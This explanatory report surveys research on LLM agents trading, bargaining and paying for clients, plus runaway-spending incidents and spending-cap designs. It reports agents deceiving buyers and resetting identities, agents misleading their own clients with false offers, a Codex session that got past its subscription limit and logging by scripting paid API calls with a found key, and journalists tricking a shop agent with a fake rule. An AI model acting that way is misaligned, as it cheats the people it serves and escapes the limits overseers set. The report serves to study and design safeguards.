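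*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a warranty backed by a deposit. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller earned $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by passing off a poor one as good, in which case the buyer lost $4.

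A seller could attach a warranty by putting up $8, and a buyer could challenge a false claim for $1. If the challenge succeeded, the seller forfeited the $8 to the buyer. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, lying earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once *p* exceeds one quarter. Buyers have good reason to challenge because they gain $7 when they succeed.

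Over five runs, deceptive sales averaged 45.8 per run (about 13 percent of all sales) with ratings alone and 14.0 (about 3 percent) with ratings and warranties. With warranties added, sellers' profits rose by about 32 percent and buyers' total benefit nearly doubled.

The experiment was not a fair test of ratings, though, because buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer, and a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. A purely profit-seeking seller would have lied every time, with or without the warranty system, because it could leave the warranty off. GPT-4o sellers lied much less, and even less when warranties were available. The deposits cannot fully explain the improvement, and the sellers may have been responding partly to how the rules described honesty. The simulation also settled every challenge correctly. A real marketplace would need someone to judge whether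 a forecast or a market report was as good as promised, which could easily cost more than a one-cent purchase.

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers about their plans. All of them said they would sell poor quality in a final round, and 63.4 percent said they would reset their identity to clear bad reviews. But each question offered only two answers, and the question about resetting included the premise that the seller had already committed fraud. The sellers' actions are better evidence, since they reset an identity about 11 times in each run.

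### Prices below cost

In the other *Agent Bazaar* market, five firms sold an identical product for 365 simulated days. Each started with $500 and paid $1 for every unit of stock and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers came each day, compared the prices of a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of money left for good, and no new firm replaced it.

When customers compared three firms, the result depended on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash, firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and 87 percent (13 of 15) went bankrupt. With GPT-5.4, 67 percent (10 of 15) went bankrupt, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 none did. Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times. Because the few surviving Gemini and GPT-5.4 firms faced little or no competition, prices by the end averaged 3.42 times cost with Gemini and 3.69 times with GPT-5.4,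 compared with 1.94 times with Sonnet.

Bankruptcies became more common as customers compared more prices. The arithmetic of sales explains much of this. If all five firms charge different prices and have enough stock, the 30 customers divide as follows:

| Firm | Customers compare 1 price | Customers compare 3 prices | Customers compare 5 prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
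| Second cheapest | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Third cheapest | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth cheapest | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Most expensive | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The simulation taxed firms' cash at 5 percent. If it did so every day, as the profit formula implies, a firm with no sales would run out of money in about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax. Firms could therefore fail even if no one priced below cost.

Karten and colleagues told some firms to keep their prices above cost and not follow rivals down. When customers saw only one price, three such firms were enough to keep bankruptcy rates at 20 percent or lower for all three models. When customers saw three prices, Gemini firms became stable only when all five had the instruction. When customers saw all five prices, more than 65 percent of firms failed even when every firm had the instruction. The tax and the lack of sales are a likely reason, since the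 instruction forbade selling below cost but did nothing to bring in customers.

Training worked better here than it had for the car buyers. During training, the share of firms that survived rose from 21 to 87 percent. Untrained rivals benefited too, with 68 percent surviving alongside the trained firms, compared with none before. However, the training episodes lasted only 32 days, and the untrained rivals never adapted.

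Five firms that shared the customers equally would each sell six units a day and could cover their overheads at $1.33. The stable price was about $2, so customers were paying well above what the firms needed to survive. A marketplace that told all its sellers not to follow price cuts might prevent bankruptcies, but it would also keep prices high, much as a cartel does.

### Why prices rise in some experiments and collapse in others

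In the price experiments, sellers mostly charged too much, but firms in *Agent Bazaar* charged too little, at least at first. Four differences could explain why.

| | Fish and colleagues | Bichler and colleagues, raw price history | Karten and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Goods | Similar | Identical | Identical |
| History each seller sees | Up to 100 rounds | Its own and its rival's past prices | Rivals' latest prices and its own last 3 days |
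| Bankruptcy | No | No | Yes, with no new entrants |
| Prices | Above the competitive level | High | Below cost, then very high, with two of three models |

Identical goods make undercutting more rewarding, but they aren't enough to cause a price collapse. Bichler and colleagues' two sellers offered identical goods and still kept prices high. A rival that undercuts isn't enough either. When the same researchers paired language-model sellers with simple programs that always tried to undercut, the language models posted high prices and the programs priced just below them.

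Limited price history or short-sightedness probably matters more. Firms in *Agent Bazaar* saw only their rivals' latest prices, so they could hardly learn how a rival had responded to earlier price cuts. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers also ended up pricing close to cost.

Firms have another reason to undercut each other because no new firms replace those that go bankrupt. At $1.94, each of five Sonnet firms would earn about $3.60 a day after overheads, before tax. A lone survivor charging $3.42 to all 30 customers would earn about $71. Selling below cost could therefore be a reasonable gamble for a firm that expected to outlast its rivals, although the bankruptcy rates do not show whether the models reasoned this way.

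Instructions can raise or lower prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment and also found that wording changed prices. A warning against collusion lowered prices but left them above the competitive level, while a rule that charged sellers for expected damages brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that behaved at random had the largest effect and pushed prices below the competitive level for the three-seller market.

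Garra's result suggests that new sellers entering the market could stop existing sellers from keeping prices high, but might also drive prices too low for sellers to stay in business. Entry should also make it harder for the survivor of a price war to charge more than three times its costs. Karten and colleagues did not allow entry, so their simulation cannot show how long such a price would last if new sellers could enter easily.

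## Trials in which agents bought or bargained for a client

A client who hands a purchase to an agent mainly wants to know what it will cost. Several studies have measured this by giving agents a client, a budget and something to buy or sell. In two of them, real money or belongings changed hands.

### Purchases checked against receipts

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave twelve language models a wallet and had them buy data through x402. Each model attempted 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions, and every purchase settled in USDC on the Solana blockchain. The research questions drew on live sources, while the payment tasks used simulated sellers that differed in price and honesty but shared one receiving wallet. The client set a small budget and required an expense report.

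In one easy task, the agent had to calculate the combined market value of two companies. All twelve models bought the same two share prices and two company filings, spent three cents and passed. In 26 adversarial tasks, the main difficulty was a dishonest seller, which might ask for a second payment, quote more than its listed price or deliver the wrong item.

The researchers graded payment tasks by fixed rules rather than a language model's judgment. Their software compared each seller's quote with the transfer on the blockchain, the item delivered and the agent's expense report, so an agent that valued every company correctly still failed if it had paid twice for one filing. Agents could have run similar checks, because they could see the listed prices and their own past purchases.

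On 108 occasions, a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, and the agent paid on 52 of them. Agents also accepted 60 of the 343 quotes that were above the listed price. These two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 scams that the researchers recorded.

Models differed sharply in how often they paid repeat charges. Five of the twelve never paid twice. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model from the same developer, paid all nine. If the other models also received about nine requests each, the seven that ever paid twice did so more than 80 percent of the time.

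Overall success varied just as widely. In the table, the cost of a task includes data and inference, and the last column shows the total cost of all tasks, including failed ones, divided by the number of successful tasks.

| Model | Tasks passed (of 80) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Average cost per task | Cost per task passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | $1.15 | $1.17 |
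| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 | $1.43 | $1.45 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 25 | $0.28 | $0.29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 26 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 | $0.44 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 9 | $0.28 | $0.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 | $0.07 | $0.15 |

Sonnet passed all 27 tasks that mainly tested budgeting but only 7 of the 26 adversarial ones, so an agent that stays within its budget may still be easy to cheat.

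Each model attempted each task only once, and 79 passes out of 80 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 93 percent. At that rate, an agent that did 1,000 such tasks a day would fail 70 of them. The sums were also tiny, and an agent might check a $500 invoice more carefully than a charge of a tenth of a cent. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, runs the gateway through which the researchers ran all twelve models, so it has a commercial interest in agents that spend money. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a separate test in which models also differed. Nine models made 6,156 simulated shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal 37 percent of the time, but Claude Opus never did.

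### One filing, paid for twice

In one of the published tasks, a client wanted the value of three companies and the profit on three bets, and had a budget of 2.4 cents for data. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both made 12 purchases for a tenth of a cent each. A seller called hoagoa-hub then asked both to pay again for a filing sheet.

Sonnet paid the extra tenth of a cent and failed the task with a total bill of 1.3 cents. Opus refused to pay it, bought the sheet from another seller for one cent, and passed with a total bill of 2.2 cents.

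Paying twice therefore cost nine-tenths of a cent less here, and a client who looked only at the bill might have preferred Sonnet. The grading rule makes more sense when the agent will deal with the same seller again, because a seller that learns an agent will pay twice can ask for a third payment. Sonnet had enough left in its budget for eleven more such charges.

### Why inference outweighs the data

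Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of a client's spending each model wasted. They counted the whole cost of a failed payment task as waste. For a research answer they counted the share of points it missed, so an answer that scored 80 out of 100 wasted 20 percent of its cost. For each kind of work,

wasted share = sum of (cost of each task × share failed) / sum of costs.

A $3 answer that scores 60 out of 100 wastes 40 percent of its price, or $1.20. If the client also buys a $1 answer that scores 100, the wasted share is $1.20 of $4, or 30 percent. The main estimate assumes that a client spends $50 on payment tasks and $50 on research. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7 percent of the payment money and 39.2 percent of the research money, about $21 in total, which was the least of the twelve models. GPT-6 Luna wasted the most, $70.80.

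Agents spent most of this money on inference, reading what they had bought and reasoning about it, rather than on paying sellers for data. On research questions, Fable 5.2 spent an average of $2.20 on inference and 0.7 cents on data. Even Luna spent more on inference (1.5 cents) than on data (1.1 cents). In the published examples, a web search cost one cent and the contents of a page cost a fifth of a cent.

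The waste estimate is therefore a poor measure of overcharging. If an agent makes a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent, the task's whole cost counts as waste, and Sonnet's payment tasks cost about 44 cents on average. The estimate also makes expensive models look better, because it measures waste per dollar rather than per question. By the same formula, Fable 5.2 wasted about 87 cents on a typical research question, and Luna wasted less than two cents. But Fable's answers were much better, scoring 74 on average against Luna's 42, so a client about to invest based on the answer might still choose Fable.

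All twelve models tended to spend more on the questions they answered worst. GPT-6 Astra, for example, missed 31 percent of the available points when every question counted equally, but 65.5 percent when the researchers weighted questions by cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the twelve models tested, first graded the research answers, but the researchers then reviewed every score by hand.

### An office market with unequal agents

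The sellers in the payment tasks set prices, and the agents could only accept, refuse or go elsewhere. When an agent can haggle, its client may lose money without anyone cheating. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with people's own belongings. In December 2025, the company set up a week-long classified-ads market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system, without consulting their clients again.

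Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants completed a survey before learning that one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents had struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

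Anthropic compared the models on items that sold in more than one version of the market. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If the model made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time for sellers and 1.5 percent for buyers. The median item sold for $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. At the real market's average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases per person, the two gaps would add up to about $14.

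Opus also completed about two more deals per person. Several other differences were too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance:

- An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.
- Participants rated their satisfaction with Opus's deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale.
- Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results.
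- Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not make items more likely to sell or reduce what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

People did not perceive the price gap as unfair. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), the average rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Participants had seen the results of all four markets before rating the deals, but each person's purchases differed between markets, which made prices hard to compare. The average could also hide some perceived unfairness. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, ratings of deals that hurt Haiku's buyers would partly cancel ratings of deals that hurt its sellers.

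The trial probably understates what a determined opponent could do. The participants were colleagues who volunteered and were spending their employer's money, and one told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice". The comparison between models comes from the two mixed markets, where no goods changed hands, and Anthropic ran each market only once. Anthropic notes that Opus may have picked better opportunities, which would exaggerate its advantage in price. Anthropic also sells both models and benefits if customers believe the stronger one is worth the money.

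Its sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), partly addressed the single-run problem. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and the researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. But the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their clients. After a five-minute chat, an agent picked the book its client preferred from a pair 61 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. The same weakness had appeared in Project Deal, where one agent bought its client a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

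### Budgets and bargaining in older models

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found unequal bargaining before either Anthropic trial, in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They tested nine models that are now old. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated over real products, from electronics to houses, but no money changed hands. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. Each agent had instructions to reject any deal that exceeded the buyer's budget or lost the seller money, respectively.

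The weaker models often broke these limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its budget in 11.8 percent of cases and sold below cost in 7.9 percent. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 1.7 and 0.5 percent. Every case of overspending involved a client whose budget was below the product's retail price.

Clients with large budgets lost money in another way, because their agents tended to accept the first offer they could afford. Their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller than with the tightest budgets. Some agents paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked about the budget and the agent revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary.

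Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weaker agent by comparing 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones. Weak buyers paid up to about 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 did when it faced a copy of itself. Weak sellers took in 9.5 percent less on average, and GPT-3.5 took in 14 percent less. A seller still has to pay for its stock, so its profit would fall by a larger percentage than its revenue. Houses dominate these averages, with a typical payment of about $1.4 million, so the percentages may not apply to cheap goods.

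Newer agents still break budgets. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 combinations of models and settings on filling shopping baskets and applying coupons, and 85 percent of the results stayed within a stated maximum. When the client asked to spend "around" an amount, only 49 percent came close enough, and the others often missed because the agent spent too little. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that agents failed nearly half the time when Visa tested them on ordinary shopping jobs such as buying a television.

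### Who still loses as models improve

Better models protect their clients from losses that an agent can detect by checking. GPT-6 Astra was never scammed on the payment tasks, though it encountered traps 127 times. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern in 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts. With the weakest class of models, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 percent with the middle class and zero with the strongest. Most of the bad contracts came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering.

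A short program can sometimes provide this protection without a better model. It could compare each quote with the listed price and search past receipts for the same item. Chen and colleagues recommend both checks before any payment. The checks would have caught the two tricks behind 79 percent of their recorded scams. They would help less against the invented product features common among simulated traders, because no receipt or price list can disprove them.

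In bargaining, the two sides divide a fixed gain, so every dollar that a better agent saves its client comes from the other side. If everyone's agent improved equally, the side with the weaker agent would still get the worse deal. In Liang and Xu's trials with two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini got 35 percent of the gain when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52 percent when it bought from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini very rarely accepted a losing contract, so a model can avoid outright mistakes and still get a worse deal from a stronger one.

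Some of this is hard bargaining and some is exploitation, such as when a buyer reveals its budget and the seller raises the price to match. Project Deal's figures do not distinguish between them.

The losses do not always fall on clients with cheap agents. When Liang and Xu matched the strongest models from three companies against one another, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent of the gain as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent. Price also did not predict which models fell for scams on the payment tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 26 cents a task and fell for no scams, while Sonnet 5.5 cost 44 cents and paid every repeat charge. A client could have avoided most of the losses by choosing a different model at a similar or lower price.

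GPT-6 Luna cost 15 cents per successful task, less than any other model in the table, even though it failed more than half of its tasks. It might be a reasonable choice for a client who could recognize and discard the failures, since each overcharge is worth a fraction of a cent, but most clients could not recognize a failure without doing the checks themselves. Agents may also check less when they have to pay to do it. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they had vague instructions and had to pay to inspect product details.

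Clients who use better models therefore avoid the simplest forms of exploitation, but people whose agents are weaker or badly chosen remain exposed. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and a credential system that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credential system would remove the advantage of having a stronger agent, but it would also reduce the number of trading partners. A simpler solution is to post the same price for every buyer, as many x402 services already do, though the seller can still set that price too high.

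### What an agent reveals, and when it asks

As agents become better at representing their clients, the clients may lose more because the agents reveal how much they would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an agent shopped for headphones while a second language model read the conversation and guessed the most the client would pay. In one version, the agent received only a description of the client, such as a consultant who flies often. The guess rose by about a dollar for every extra dollar the client was meant to be willing to pay. Removing identifying details from the transcript hardly changed this, because the agent's questions and reactions still reflected how rich the client was.

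When the agent instead received a dollar budget and an order to keep it secret, the guess rose by only about 21 cents per dollar. An agent given a budget but no description therefore reveals less to the seller, but it also knows less about what its client wants. Alavi and Nozari measured only the guesses, not whether sellers used them to charge more.

Agents can also consult their clients during a negotiation, which Project Deal did not allow. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could consult a simulated client with agents that had the client's preferences in writing from the start. Across seven games and eight models, consultation raised payouts by an average of 13.7 percent. The gain disappeared when the client gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you". A proper discussion at the start was enough to recover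 about half the gain. Agents with a client present were about twice as likely to mislead or pressure the other side. In 14.3 percent of games they also misled or pressured their own client, for example by reporting a better offer than the other side had made. This behavior did not improve the results.

An experiment with human participants suggests that a person's involvement can also reduce gains. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) let people in a trading game get advice from an AI, get feedback on their own plans, or hand their turn over to it. Only the option to hand over a turn significantly raised the group's total gains, but just 19 percent of participants preferred it, while 44 percent preferred advice. The AI played this game better than people do, so participants who filtered its advice tended to do worse as a result. In the simulated negotiations, by contrast, the client gave the agent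 useful guidance. Asking the client therefore helps most when the agent is unsure what the client wants and the purchase is large enough to justify the interruption.

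## Runaway spending: reported incidents and the limits meant to prevent them

An agent that pays twice for one filing may waste only a tenth of a cent. The mistake becomes expensive if the agent repeats it all night or delegates the job to hundreds of other agents that do the same. In the best-documented cases, AI agents cost their owners hundreds or thousands of dollars, while an older accident in automated stock trading cost $460 million.

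### How small charges add up

A loop costs the price of each purchase, times the number of purchases per second, times the delay before someone stops it. For the agent in the earlier example, which bought one-cent price updates all night, that is

$0.01 × 10 × 28,800 seconds = $2,880.

If the agent's principal noticed after five minutes, the loss would be $30. The job usually determines the price and the rate, so the delay in noticing is the easiest of the three to reduce.

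Loops that call a language model can also get more expensive as they run, because many agents add each failed attempt to the model's next input. If the first attempt costs one cent and each later one costs a cent more than the last, 100 attempts cost $50.50 instead of $1. An attacker can cause such growth. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes a study in which a malicious tool raised the cost of a query up to 658 times. The agent still completed its task, so its owner had no failed job to investigate.

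Delegation multiplies the spending again. If an agent hires five others, each of those hires five more, and this continues through four levels below the first agent, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents. With a limit of $10 each, they can spend $7,810 in total without any agent exceeding its limit. Stopping one level earlier would reduce this to 156 agents and $1,560. In practice, one user in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, counted roughly 120 sub-agents in a single thread.

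### Four documented cases

The most expensive case predates language models. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital was running new code in its stock-order router. Some orders triggered an old defect that stopped the router from registering when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) put the loss at more than $460 million. Knight bore the loss and nearly went bankrupt. The financial news site Finextra reported that a group of investors rescued the firm, which later merged with Getco.

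Knight had warnings and limits, but neither stopped the orders. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, according to Finance Magnates. Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. The firm also had a tool that monitored its risk against preset capital limits. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a case summary for law students, says the tool had no link to order entry, so going over a limit did not halt trading. A federal rule in effect since 2011 required brokers to have controls against duplicate orders and orders above such limits, according to the law firm WilmerHale.

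In May 2026, an operator gave an AI agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five large servers and other services, then ran its setup template repeatedly, duplicating everything. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports a bill of $6,531.30. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the operator noticed about a day later, when the charge reached their card. AWS then cut the bill to $1,894.

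Two months later, a developer divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the developer's own account, reports that one session used up its subscription allowance and kept working by writing scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service with a key from a settings file in its working folder. The instructions had banned the ChatGPT website but had not mentioned the paid service. The scripts made 1,917 requests in one day and cost about $453. They also ran up an unknown amount with Google, using a key from the same file.

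Codex's log did not record calls made by the scripts, so the developer found the charges on the billing page. OpenAI and Google both refused to compensate the developer, who paid the bill. The agent was doing its assigned work in a way that cost money nobody had approved, whereas Knight's router was repeating a failed step.

The fourth case was a deliberate test. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, called Claudius, run small office shops, ordering stock and setting prices. The first version, in Anthropic's office, lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal try to break the system in the newspaper's newsroom.

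At first Claudius refused to order a PlayStation "under any conditions". Nearly 70 journalists then joined the chat, and one used a fake company rule to persuade it to stop charging. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, according to the Journal's article as republished by the Greek news outlet To Vima, though the Journal later returned the PlayStation. Much of the loss came from journalists deceiving the agent to get free goods. The losses were visible within days, but the trial ran for three weeks because its purpose was to find such weaknesses. Published accounts do not identify who covered the loss.

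### Why the number of cases says little about the risk

These cases show that runaway spending happens and how it starts, but they don't show how often it happens. People publish surprising bills more readily than ordinary ones, and companies may keep their accidents private. Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period.

The largest collection of reports, *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), has the same limit. It gathers 63 confirmed budget overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects, covering 2023 to April 2026. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. The paper's wider catalog of 110 entries also includes missing features and requests. Retry loops formed the biggest group in that catalog, with 27 entries, and delegation accounted for 11, although two people who independently sorted the entries agreed only moderately on the groups.

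Khan searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", so the catalog was certain to contain failures. Khan also checked 20 popular projects chosen without that filter and found similar reports in 12. This supports the conclusion that the problem recurs across different software, but it does not measure how often agents fail. Khan found no case in which developers had prevented an overrun before at least one user paid for it.

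Incident databases can mix accidents with tests. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) lists Project Vend as an incident, although its organizers had invited people to manipulate the agent. Some popular stories are also poorly sourced. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces a story about four agents messaging each other to one Medium post, while *AI Agent Cost Explosions and How We Fixed Them with Quota Governance* gives almost the same figure for a customer-data agent stuck in a loop over a weekend. Counting these as separate incidents would be risky.

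Agents can also run up a large bill while working as intended. According to Tom's Hardware, Peter Steinberger, a developer at OpenAI, reported that model use by about 100 agents cost $1.3 million in 30 days. The agents were reviewing code and finding security flaws, and OpenAI covered the cost.

None of the four cases involved one AI agent paying another through x402. The AWS and OpenAI accounts could keep accruing charges or recharge automatically, whereas an x402 wallet cannot spend tokens it doesn't hold. The same causes could still lead to runaway spending between agents, because an agent can retry a purchase from another agent as easily as it can retry a model call.

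### What different caps allow

The effect of a spending cap depends on what it counts. The table shows how several limits would affect the overnight loop and the group of 781 agents, assuming the wallet checks each limit before it pays.

| Limit | Most the overnight loop can spend | Most 781 agents can spend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 per payment | $2,880 | No fixed total |
| $100 per agent per day | $100, or $200 if the cap resets at midnight | $78,100 a day |
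| $10 per agent per task | $10 | $7,810 |
| $10 per task, shared by all agents | $10 | $10 |
| $50 shared prepaid wallet, no refill | $50 | $50 |
| Human approval above $1 per payment | $2,880 | No fixed total |

A cap on each payment blocks a single excessive purchase, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, points out that a series of valid transactions can still exceed the intended total. An agent can also avoid the cap by splitting a $5 purchase into ten payments of 50 cents.

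Daily and monthly caps limit the total, but they let a faulty task use money meant for other tasks. If a team has $3,000 a month, the overnight loop could spend $2,880 on the first night and leave only $120 for all the other agents. Microsoft therefore argues for limits on each run of an agent, which can stop a faulty run while it is still going. Such a limit works best when the cost of a task is predictable. If normal tasks cost anywhere from $1 to $200, a $200 cap lets a faulty task that should cost $1 waste $199.

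AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, InfoQ reports, so a budget based on that data may trigger only after the money is spent. The delay also helps thieves. Attackers with stolen keys ran up $14,000 of model use in one day at a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. AWS logs new servers and model calls within minutes, so an alarm on those actions can go off much sooner than one on the bill.

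Even with an up-to-date total, an agent can overspend if the software checks that total only after each purchase. An agent with one cent left could then make a $5 model call before the limit stopped it. Khan tested a system that set aside the highest expected cost before each call and refused the call if the budget could not cover it. The system never exceeded its cap. Some common limits on the number of steps allowed costs to reach about 14 times the dollar cap, because they capped the number of calls regardless of price.

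Khan's default method for setting money aside reserved four to six times what model calls actually cost, so $500 of daily use could tie up $3,000. The price of a model call depends on how much the model writes, which nobody knows in advance. Fixed-price x402 purchases avoid this problem because the agent receives the exact price before it signs.

### Sharing one budget among many agents

A spending limit can fail when several agents draw on the same budget at once. Suppose $9 of a $10 budget has been spent and two agents each want a $1 report. Both check the balance, see $1 left and buy, which brings the total to $11. Khan reproduced this kind of error with a small program, which overspent in all 30 runs. A version that let only one agent check and spend at a time never overspent.

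When agents delegate work, they need a limit on their total spending as well as a limit for each agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes budgets whose ceilings cannot rise as work passes down the chain, so an agent cannot give a helper more spending authority than it has itself. But if an agent with a $10 ceiling gave five helpers the same ceiling, and nobody tracked the total, the six agents could still spend $60.

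*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, fixes this by reserving each helper's limit out of its parent's remaining budget and deducting the helper's spending from the parent's account, so the whole tree stays within the first agent's limit. If a $10 budget is divided equally among the 781 agents, each gets about 1.3 cents. Many of them would be unable to buy anything, which might be a useful sign that the first agent had hired too many.

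Agents that share a budget can overspend it when a message is lost. Suppose a parent agent gives a helper $2, the helper pays a seller, and the confirmation never arrives. The parent assumes that the purchase failed and gives the same $2 to another helper, which spends it again. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes holding such money in quarantine. Before accepting a purchase, a gateway also checks for a signed permit with an identifier that exposes repeats. The system stayed within budget in tests with crashes, retries and late payments. The drawback is that money can sit unused while the system works out what happened.

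These schemes work only if every payment passes through the shared control. In the Codex case, the agent's scripts used a key that bypassed both the subscription limit and the agent's log. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even when the software directing the agent misbehaves. Keeping a payment key where the agent cannot read it also prevents the agent from writing scripts that use it.

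### Signatures and prepaid money

Signed authorizations do little to stop an agent stuck in a purchasing loop, because the agent signs a new one for every purchase and each is valid. An AP2 mandate that allows "price updates up to one cent" will not stop 288,000 such purchases unless it also limits total spending or the number of purchases.

Standing permission can also outlast the reason for it. *SoK* notes that users usually grant it in advance, without the purpose being checked again before later payments. If a client needed copper prices for a report due on Monday, purchases on Tuesday could still satisfy the mandate. An expiry date would prevent those purchases, but it wouldn't stop an agent that had misunderstood the job from making mistaken purchases on Sunday.

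A prepaid balance sets a firmer limit, as long as it doesn't refill automatically. Fortune (2026) described a chief executive whose wallet for AI use added $1,000 from his card whenever it ran out, and he kept working over dinner until he saw the total. The Codex user's account also recharged three times, for a total of $329.25. The July bill reached $812.47 despite a $600 spending limit and alerts at 80 and 100 percent.

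*GPT-5.6*, another forum report from the same month, describes a Codex session that made 25,000 calls and produced nothing, apparently because the program kept restarting. The session consumed a fixed usage allowance, so the user lost access and working time but didn't get a large bill.

### Asking a person first

Having a person approve every micropayment is impractical, since reviewing 10,000 purchases at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours. Requiring approval only for payments above a set amount reduces the work but misses the overnight loop, where no purchase costs more than a cent. A better rule would require approval each time total spending passes another $10. The loop would then pause after 1,000 purchases, or 100 seconds, and a person would have a reason to look at what the agent was buying.

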